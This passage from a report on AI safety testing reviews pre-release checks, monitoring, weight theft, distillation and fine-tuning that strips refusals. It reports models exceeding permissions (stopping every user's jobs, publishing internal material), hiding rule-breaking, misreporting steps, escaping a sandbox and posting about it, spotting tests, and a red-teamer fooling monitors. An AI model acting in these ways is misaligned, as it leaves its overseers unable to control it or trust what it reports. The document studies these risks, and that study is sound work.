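- They tested whether the model could evade safeguards, hide side tasks from a monitor or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities.
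- They measured how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down, since hidden reasoning is harder to monitor.
- They gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to earlier coding agents, and reviewed its recent behaviour in training.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important encryption keys.

The model refused to steal the weights or the keys, even under pressure. In one case it revealed malicious instructions to the user instead of following them. The team found no sign that the model was pursuing consistent goals of its own. However, it warned that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Based on its combined findings, the team recommended proceeding. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation,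 and staff began using the model.

The worst behaviour appeared later, during internal use, when Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In another, it published internal technical material against the user's wishes. Early versions also occasionally broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

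In one behavioural test, a version of the model that staff were already using had instructions to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked. The computer did not hold the model's weights.

Anthropic admits that the 24-hour check caught none of its most serious concerns, which were found through monitoring during internal use. The company changed the model's training in response and did not see behaviour as severe in the final version. It still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it for later models, with rehearsals on earlier versions. That seems right, since the check could have caught a model that was openly willing to steal its own weights. But passing it gave little evidence about rare or slow-developing failures.

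Safety tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic puts the rate at which early versions tried to hide rule-breaking below 0.001% of interactions. At a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of showing the behaviour even once, and testers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Long working sessions, which worried Anthropic most, are the hardest to produce in such numbers.

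### Restricted access against realistic conditions

Anthropic found a conflict in the check. Keeping the model away from most staff was meant to prevent harm, but a few testers could not give it the variety of work that the whole company would. Some failures appear only when a model meets an unusual obstacle, such as an outage or a missing permission, many hours into a task. A company that gives more people access during the test is more likely to see these failures, but it also gives the model more opportunities to cause harm.

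Cybersecurity tests have the same conflict. Realistic targets and a working internet connection give a better picture of what a model could do in an actual attack, but they also make mistakes more harmful. Anthropic wants the field to discuss how to balance the two.

A fully contained test also has the weakness that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In about 29% of the conversations in Anthropic's main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, the company found evidence in the model's internal activity that the model was considering whether the situation was a test. The problem recurred when Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment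 was simulated, which this time was correct. The result therefore does not show whether they would have done the same to a real company.

Monitoring can ease the conflict, because a monitor that watches and alerts people doesn't distort a test of how well the model can attack, as a classifier that blocks attacks would. Leaving such monitors out of a test therefore has no benefit, and OpenAI now requires them on these tests for its most capable models. However, Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have caught its other two main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they treated as true the model's repeated claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

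A company can also widen internal access in steps, as it might for customers. A new model could go first to a few staff with narrow permissions, then to more people and more systems as monitoring finds fewer problems. This would give testers the variety of use they lack while limiting the damage at each step. It would also slow the company's research, and speeding up that research is often why the company wants to use the model early.

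### METR's assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR concluded that companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not protect it. METR based this on findings about the agents' capabilities and tendencies, and about what the companies' safeguards would catch.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategy, staying hidden and predicting what an opponent would do. They routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at a sufficiently hard version of one programming task, according to 80,000 Hours. METR knew of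 no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something extreme to gain lasting power.

To test the safeguards, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile Claude. Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read Rein's planning notes would have caught Rein almost at once, and the companies' models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Rein estimated that a hostile model would be caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would have to take so many actions.

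The models were also bad at judging how to avoid detection. Rein drew up 16 strategies that would evade Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

METR concluded that agents could not hide a large operation from an active investigation or survive a determined effort to shut them down, so its reassurance depends on the company investigating. The events at OpenAI that summer fit this, and they suggest that agents may not need to hide well if nobody follows up the warnings. The agents there were part of a test that OpenAI had started, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's full sense. They made little effort to stay hidden, and OpenAI began shutting them down soon after the alert on 19 July. But they had been communicating for more than two months by then, and people inside the company had seen signs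 of it twice without stopping the work.

METR also concluded that testing a model alone at release cannot show whether the company's own systems would let it cause harm. It considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk, because they can cover models that customers never see. METR expected more durable rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these assessments go out of date quickly.

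### When the test result is the danger

Some danger can remain even after a test goes as planned. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptography behind internet security. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they existed before any AI model found them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

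The dangerous product in this case was knowledge of a weakness. A company can keep a model off the market, lock its weights away or delete them, but the researchers who read the test results will still know what the model found. Access tiers do not help either, because someone who learns of the weakness does not need the model.

The companies therefore applied their controls to the findings. They told the United States government promptly, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the details. They named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

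Secrecy gives only temporary protection. Two companies reached such findings independently, so other developers with similar models could too, and the statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones. One company can often fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but this repair is slower because every organisation that relies on the weak methods has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

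A company could avoid creating such knowledge by not testing for it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing. In their statement, they cite the view of Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also argue that early findings give defenders time to act.

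That is a good reason to test a model before release, since otherwise a customer might be the first to find out what it can do. It is a weaker reason to keep developing an attack once the test has found a weakness. Defenders mostly need to know which methods to replace, and an employee could leak or an intruder could steal any further details.

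## Stolen weights, distilled copies and rival models

Any dangerous ability that a developer holds back can reach outsiders without the developer's approval, as with the cryptographic findings. Outsiders who steal the weights have the whole model, while those who distil it by training another model on its answers get part of the ability. They can also build an equally strong model themselves, which takes chips, data and skilled researchers but nothing from the first developer.

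### What a thief needs and gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while using a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids almost all of the training cost. They also need to know the network's design, but RAND thought they might be able to infer it from the weights.

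The developer's safeguards only briefly stop someone who steals the weights, since the classifiers stay with the developer and a little further training removes the refusals. Theft is therefore much worse than unauthorised use, such as the chat group's access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic could in principle cut off.

The thief needs a lot of hardware to run a large stolen model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that lists a set-up of 64 or more AI chips for running it. Most people who download Kimi K3 cannot run it themselves, and a stolen model of that size would not run on a laptop either. But a government or large company would have the chips, and a well-funded criminal group might rent them.

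### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

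| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

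Each level restricts researchers more than the last. SL2 keeps weights on servers and off personal devices. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which works because the files are so large. SL5 keeps all weights, except the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

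The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought was unnecessary or unworkable.

### What developers say about their own security

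METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven included measures to protect weights, and several described the attackers they meant to stop. Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models covered criminal groups, corporate spies, its own employees and untargeted state hacking, but not state attacks designed for a specific target. Microsoft promised protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for high-risk models. Both levels of protection are close to SL3.

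Google DeepMind used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research. It recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate that research, but said the whole field would have to adopt it together. xAI said its security could already stop a "motivated non-state actor". OpenAI listed security practices, such as access management and audits, without naming a level.

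These policies mostly state companies' intentions, and none of those described here included a promise to stop a determined state from stealing the weights. The models of 2026 are valuable enough to justify a state's effort to steal them. Anthropic evidently thought its protection needed to improve, since Amodei cited weight security as one reason for delaying the company's next training run.

Outsiders can rarely check such statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of whole companies, including their information security, with four levels of assurance. It describes the lowest level, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, as the peak of current practice. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

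### Why weights need protection before release

RAND considered five settings in which a company must protect its weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to customers through an API, and copies that run on another organisation's machines. The first three can come before release. A poorly protected copy in any setting lets a thief bypass strong security everywhere else.

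Better security also cannot protect weights that have already been stolen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model spends six months in internal use and then six months on sale. The chance of theft is 1% a month with weak security and 0.1% with strong security. If the company strengthens security only on release day, the chance of theft over the year is 6.4%, nearly all of it from the months before release. With strong security from the start of internal use, the chance is 1.2%.

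Under OpenAI's policy, models rated High needed safeguards against misuse before release, but they needed security controls "as they are developed". Those controls should be in place by the end of training, and preferably earlier, because a copy saved near the end of a run may have most of the finished model's ability. Some of RAND's measures take years to build, so a company has to start on them well before it trains the model that needs them.

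### Copying through customer accounts

Distillers use the same service as customers, so access controls at release can hinder them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly sought skill in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

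Most of the requests would have looked harmless individually. Anthropic identified the campaigns from their volume and repetition, and from technical records that linked the accounts. Identity checks on single accounts are a weak defence, because one reseller can run thousands of accounts at once.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. *Tens of thousands of fake accounts launch "distillation attacks"* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Taiwannet, reports that in June Anthropic told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. At the peak, more than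 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or about 850 each.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of sending its customers' questions to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as its own, and training on them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* puts Moonshot's total at 23 million exchanges from May to July. Such traffic is harder to spot because it consists of real people's questions.

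American agencies support the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their model development. It says Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China rejects the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They measure how much was copied but not how much the copies improved.

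The agencies advise developers to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Some copying would continue anyway. Tom's Hardware notes that developers abroad also buy logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts. Taiwannet, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Google legally sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that stopping distillation completely is very hard but slowing it is worth the effort, according to Adevărul's *Thousands of fake accounts used to access Anthropic's models*.

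### How much dangerous ability a copy picks up

A safeguarded model refuses many dangerous requests, so a distiller collects few direct examples of dangerous work. Like data filtering, these refusals probably work better on facts than on skills. A copy can't learn facts about a pathogen that the answers leave out, but it can learn the coding and reasoning behind software attacks from thousands of harmless answers. Distillation could therefore make a model better at hacking even if none of the copied answers contains an attack.

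The evidence on this is indirect, and the best of it concerns Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on attack tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on exploiting 41 known browser flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% |
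| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Kimi K3 had reached first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard in the same month. Excellent coding and mediocre attack skills are roughly what one would expect if Moonshot had learned from a model with working safeguards, such as Fable 5. The Decoder also suggests in its headline that distillation may explain the gap.

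But Kimi K3 trailed in other areas too, so a general lag could account for much of the difference. Copying may also explain little of its high scores. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation is "clearly nothing close to the whole story". He attributes many of the model's gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model at the time. Its preliminary score on one general index exactly matched the existing trend for Chinese models.

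Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Anthropic had warned in February that distilled copies were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A company that distils a model can train refusals into its own version, but the original developer does not control whether it does.

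### How far behind rival models are

A rival that develops its own model still benefits if the first developer's methods leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that these methods are harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of them. Leaked methods could make dangerous abilities easier to develop even if the weights stay secure.

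Researchers usually estimate a rival's lag by finding when the best closed models first reached the scores that the best open-weight models have now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The gap in attack skills is larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated it at six to seven months in October in *Open-weight models*.

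| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, in NDTV | July | Attack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Attack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General scores | 93 days |

The general estimates of how far open models lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

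AISI's estimate was lower than its figure of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in attack skills seems to have narrowed. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up around August 2027. This forecast is weak because it assumes that neither trend changes and because Mozilla campaigns for open models.

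### How long a restricted release protects anyone

A restriction stops protecting people once an unrestricted model of similar ability appears, whether that is a stolen copy, an open-weight model or a rival's product with poor safeguards. The protection can therefore last no longer than open-weight models take to catch up, provided someone keeps publishing them.

A lag of six to seven months in attack skills between closed and open-weight models means that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would have lost most of its value by October or November. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight model in mid-October matched the closed models of March or April. With the same lag, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, announced on 1 September, would arrive around March 2027. If open-weight models caught up in attack skills as quickly as in Raschka's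 general scores, that equivalent would already be due.

Whether that is enough time depends on how long repairs take. Suppose defenders take one month to find the flaws in a widely used program and another to write the fixes, and most users take three more to install them. With a lag of six months, they finish a month early. With a lag of three months, the fixes exist but many machines remain open to attack, and the published fixes can show attackers where the flaws were. If defenders had to wait two months for access, they would finish too late in either case.

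Two things lengthen the useful period. First, the estimates start when a closed model becomes available, but its developer can look for flaws as soon as it has the model, as Anthropic could during the six weeks it used Mythos Preview internally. Second, the best open-weight models are too large for most people to run. On the index that Mozilla used, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. However, attackers can still rent access to the strongest open-weight models.

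### Time for repairs, or a burden on defenders

Supporters of restriction argue that even a few months' delay is valuable. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are their best example. Delay also reduces the number of people who have the ability at any one time. Most criminals don't train models or steal weights, so they have to wait until someone else publishes a model they can use.

Critics reply that attackers will have similar tools within months, and that until then honest defenders face paperwork and refusals like those Hugging Face met during its emergency. The restriction also becomes somewhat less effective each time someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Kimi K3 is weaker than the public version of Claude, but it may already be more useful to a criminal because it will write an attack and Claude will refuse.

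Some critics conclude that American companies should remove their classifiers, since the capabilities have already spread. Mowshowitz disagrees, and the test results support him. The leading American models took full control in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none, so removing the safeguards would have given attackers something they could not get from an open-weight model. The results better support faster vetting, since a slow approval process uses up the time that the restriction is supposed to provide.

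The case for delay also varies by subject. Software makers can issue an update within weeks, but people can't be protected from a new pathogen in a similar way. In biology, a few months' delay mainly shortens the time in which someone could misuse the ability, and defenders are unlikely to have removed the danger by the end. Developers therefore have more reason in biology to keep dangerous knowledge out of their public models altogether.

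Cryptography falls in between, because replacements exist but take a long time to install. If open-weight models lag the December announcement by three to seven months, they could find the same weaknesses between March and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish replacing the weak methods in their own systems by the end of June. Many organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer.

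## Fine-tuning: changes to a model after it has passed its checks

A safety test applies only to the weights that were tested, and fine-tuning changes those weights. After a model passes every check at release, someone else can fine-tune it within a few hours into a model that would fail them. Unlike a distilled copy, the fine-tuned model starts with everything the original learned.

Toh and Jain describe how a model can change after it has been tested. A developer tests model A and publishes it. Other people retrain it, merge it with other models or connect it to new tools, producing A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, then upload the results for others to change again. Nobody has to test these versions before using them. People have deliberately removed the refusals from some versions, others have lost some refusals by accident, and a few may be able to do things that A could not.

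### How little it takes to remove refusals

Refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, so someone who wants to recover a dangerous one only has to undo the refusals. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat for under $200, and Toh and Jain cite several similar results from the same period. Yang and colleagues needed roughly 100 training examples. Qi and colleagues needed only a few, and found that even harmless training data weakened a model's refusals. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service.

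By 2026, removing a model's safeguards no longer required a researcher. Financial Times reporters did it to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions about biological weapons that the original had refused. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the reporters that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The toolmaker had also altered Google's Gemma 4 in this way within 90 minutes of its release.

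WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered in one popular way, compared with about 600 in 2024. These counts show how easy the change has become, but they don't measure the resulting harm. Many people probably download altered models because ordinary ones also refuse innocent requests. The evidence of harm is firmer for image models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

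Crude retraining can damage a model's general ability, and an altered model is dangerous only if it still works well. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, and kept only results that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. It then measured how fully each model helped with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74 for every model, including the five that had extra protection against such tampering.

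### Why protective training wears off

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, mostly in one of two ways. Some methods are meant to keep harmful training from having any effect. Others let the training remove the refusals but are meant to make the model lose its general abilities too, so that it is useless to the attacker.

Both designs have performed well in their inventors' tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best result in tests by other people was several hundred steps.

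In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences against fine-tuning attacks and found that each one prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who trains briefly or changes the weights only slightly. The developer has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then get past it by training for longer or changing the weights more.

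They tested six of the defences on four open-weight models at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. They used the same hostile training throughout and only continued it for longer. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the scale that Hossain and colleagues used. For one model at the highest speed, all six protected versions finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one.

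One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is the aim of the second design. All four models were also small, at around 7 or 8 billion parameters. But an attacker needs only one route that works, so a defence that holds on one model out of four gives little assurance to a developer about to publish weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this burdensome.

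### Teaching an ability the model lacks

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access only to what the model has already learned. Adding new knowledge requires good training data, expertise and far more computing, and the result depends on what the earlier training covered. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* models, which were trained without the relevant biology, learned little of it until the retraining became extensive.

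OpenAI tested both kinds of change before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could continue training one. The researchers then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger version, gpt-oss-120b.

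OpenAI first trained away the refusals, which cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero with no real loss of ability. On one test, which asked for long written answers about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it always refused, but after the hostile training it beat the experts' score. The result would have been badly misleading if OpenAI had tested only the version it was about to publish.

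Next, the researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned more and become better at searching the web. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that task. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold.

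In cybersecurity, training the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions hardly helped. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither the trained model nor o3 completed anything without hints. Removing refusals made no difference either, because the ordinary model had never refused these tests. Most failures came from general weaknesses that a few weeks of specialist training did not fix, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning good approaches too early.

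That reassurance is now outdated. Kimi K3 can occasionally complete a simulated network attack by itself, so anyone who trained it further for hacking would start with a far more capable model. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued.

Its maker, Moonshot, has since tried to reduce the hacking ability that further training would start from. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skill, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, higher than its predecessor but below the 90.5% of a similar version without these measures. Someone with the weights could try to close that 9.5-point gap by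 further training, and the remaining general coding skill would help them. A score taken after such training would be a better guide to the risk than the 81.0%.

### Worst-case tests as a gate

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these experiments to decide whether to release the models' weights. OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not achieved this. OpenAI then asked whether release would significantly improve the biological abilities available in open models. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests, so OpenAI published the weights.

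Both answers are weaker than they look. The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss seem more dangerous relative to them than it was, because OpenAI did not put those models through the same hostile training. But comparing a release with existing models can also understate its risk. If every developer releases a model only slightly stronger than the last, each release passes while the capability available to everyone keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

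OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the method. OpenAI adopted nine, including at least part of each of the six that METR considered urgent. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for High capability in biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders can check how OpenAI measured the model but cannot tell how close it came to failing.

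OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss excluded an important case, which METR did not assess either. A biology company with ample resources could retrain the model for drug research and publish the result, and someone else could then build on that version without paying for the expensive part of the retraining. A worst-case test has to assume a budget for the attacker, but with open weights, several people can each build on the last one's work, and their combined spending could exceed that budget.

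The test can also fall short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialist training data, gave the model simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Work by Zloczower and colleagues suggests that testers could improve the test with little extra effort by recording harmfulness at many points during training, rather than once at the end, to see whether it is still rising when the budget runs out. If it is, the test has not found the worst case. Even a thorough test reflects only the training methods available at the time, and published weights stay available as methods improve.

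Testing a model after hostile training is still the best check available for an open-weight release, because the tested model is close to what an attacker would have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends such tests for models that could assist with biological weapons. Developers seldom run them, and Casper and colleagues identified gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

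### Who holds the retrained model

OpenAI had to be so cautious with gpt-oss because it could not withdraw the model after release. In April 2025, after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version for everyone. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

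A developer keeps much more control when it offers fine-tuning as a paid service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result through the API without receiving the weights. *Surgery* (2026), a study of harmful training through such services, notes that this makes the provider wholly responsible for safety. The provider can act on that responsibility because it can read the data, test the tuned model, monitor how the customer uses it and switch the model off.

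Developers also fine-tune their own models, sometimes to loosen the safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Earlier tests of the ordinary model would not have shown what that training changed.

| | Open weights | Paid fine-tuning service | Developer's own fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the training data | Anyone | The customer | The developer |
| Can the developer inspect that data? | No | Yes | Yes |
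| Can the developer test the new version? | Only by imitating attackers before release | Yes | Yes |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes | Yes, unless someone has stolen it |
| Main weakness | Refusals come off within minutes | Harmful training that looks harmless | The company checks its own work |

### Withholding fine-tuning

The simplest control is for a service to withhold fine-tuning of a new model until the developer understands the model better. Customers can still use the model, but only in the form the developer tested.

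According to a reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), an April thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the public documentation did not list any GPT-5 model as available for fine-tuning. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, counted only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as available. Most customers could therefore fine-tune older models but not the ones that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity.

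OpenAI then began to close the service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and from 2 July it turned away customers who had not recently used a tuned model. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure, but it removes this route to an altered model. Tuned copies also stop working when OpenAI retires the model they came from, which for GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027.

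When a developer withholds fine-tuning, companies lose a way to adapt its model to their own documents, style or specialist tasks. Some will turn to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any screening, and others can go to a competitor. Tessl, a software company, notes that Google still sells fine-tuning of Gemini and that Amazon's cloud service still offers it for Claude. A developer that stops offering fine-tuning therefore mostly protects its own models.

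### Screening customers' data

A service that does offer fine-tuning can inspect a customer's data before training starts. This catches crude attempts, such as uploading hundreds of requests for help making weapons, each paired with a helpful answer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, states that services can detect obviously harmful data by combining checks before, during and after training.

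Less obvious data is the difficulty. The survey recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and got past four kinds of protection:

- screening of the training data
- extra safety examples added during training
- tests of the finished model
- classifiers on the model's answers

Four imperfect checks can be nearly perfect when combined only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Someone who designs an attack with all four in mind makes them fail together.

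Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service trains 50,000 models a year, and 20 of the customers mean harm. A screen that catches 90% of hostile data and wrongly flags 1% of harmless data would stop 18 of the 20, but staff would have to review about 518 cases to find them. If a test of each finished model also caught 90% of the hostile ones, independently of the screen, the service would miss an average of 0.2 a year. If the attackers who beat the screen had also prepared for the test, the service would still miss two.

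Providers can instead try to protect the model without identifying the harmful data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) proposes a way to do this for models that write code. The provider prepares safety examples before it sees the customer's data, then trains on both together so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests while it learns the customer's task. The method is meant to work even if all of the customer's data is harmful. It requires the provider to run the training, so it cannot help once the weights are public. Because it is meant to preserve refusals, it would also do less about a customer who teaches the model a skill through individually harmless examples.

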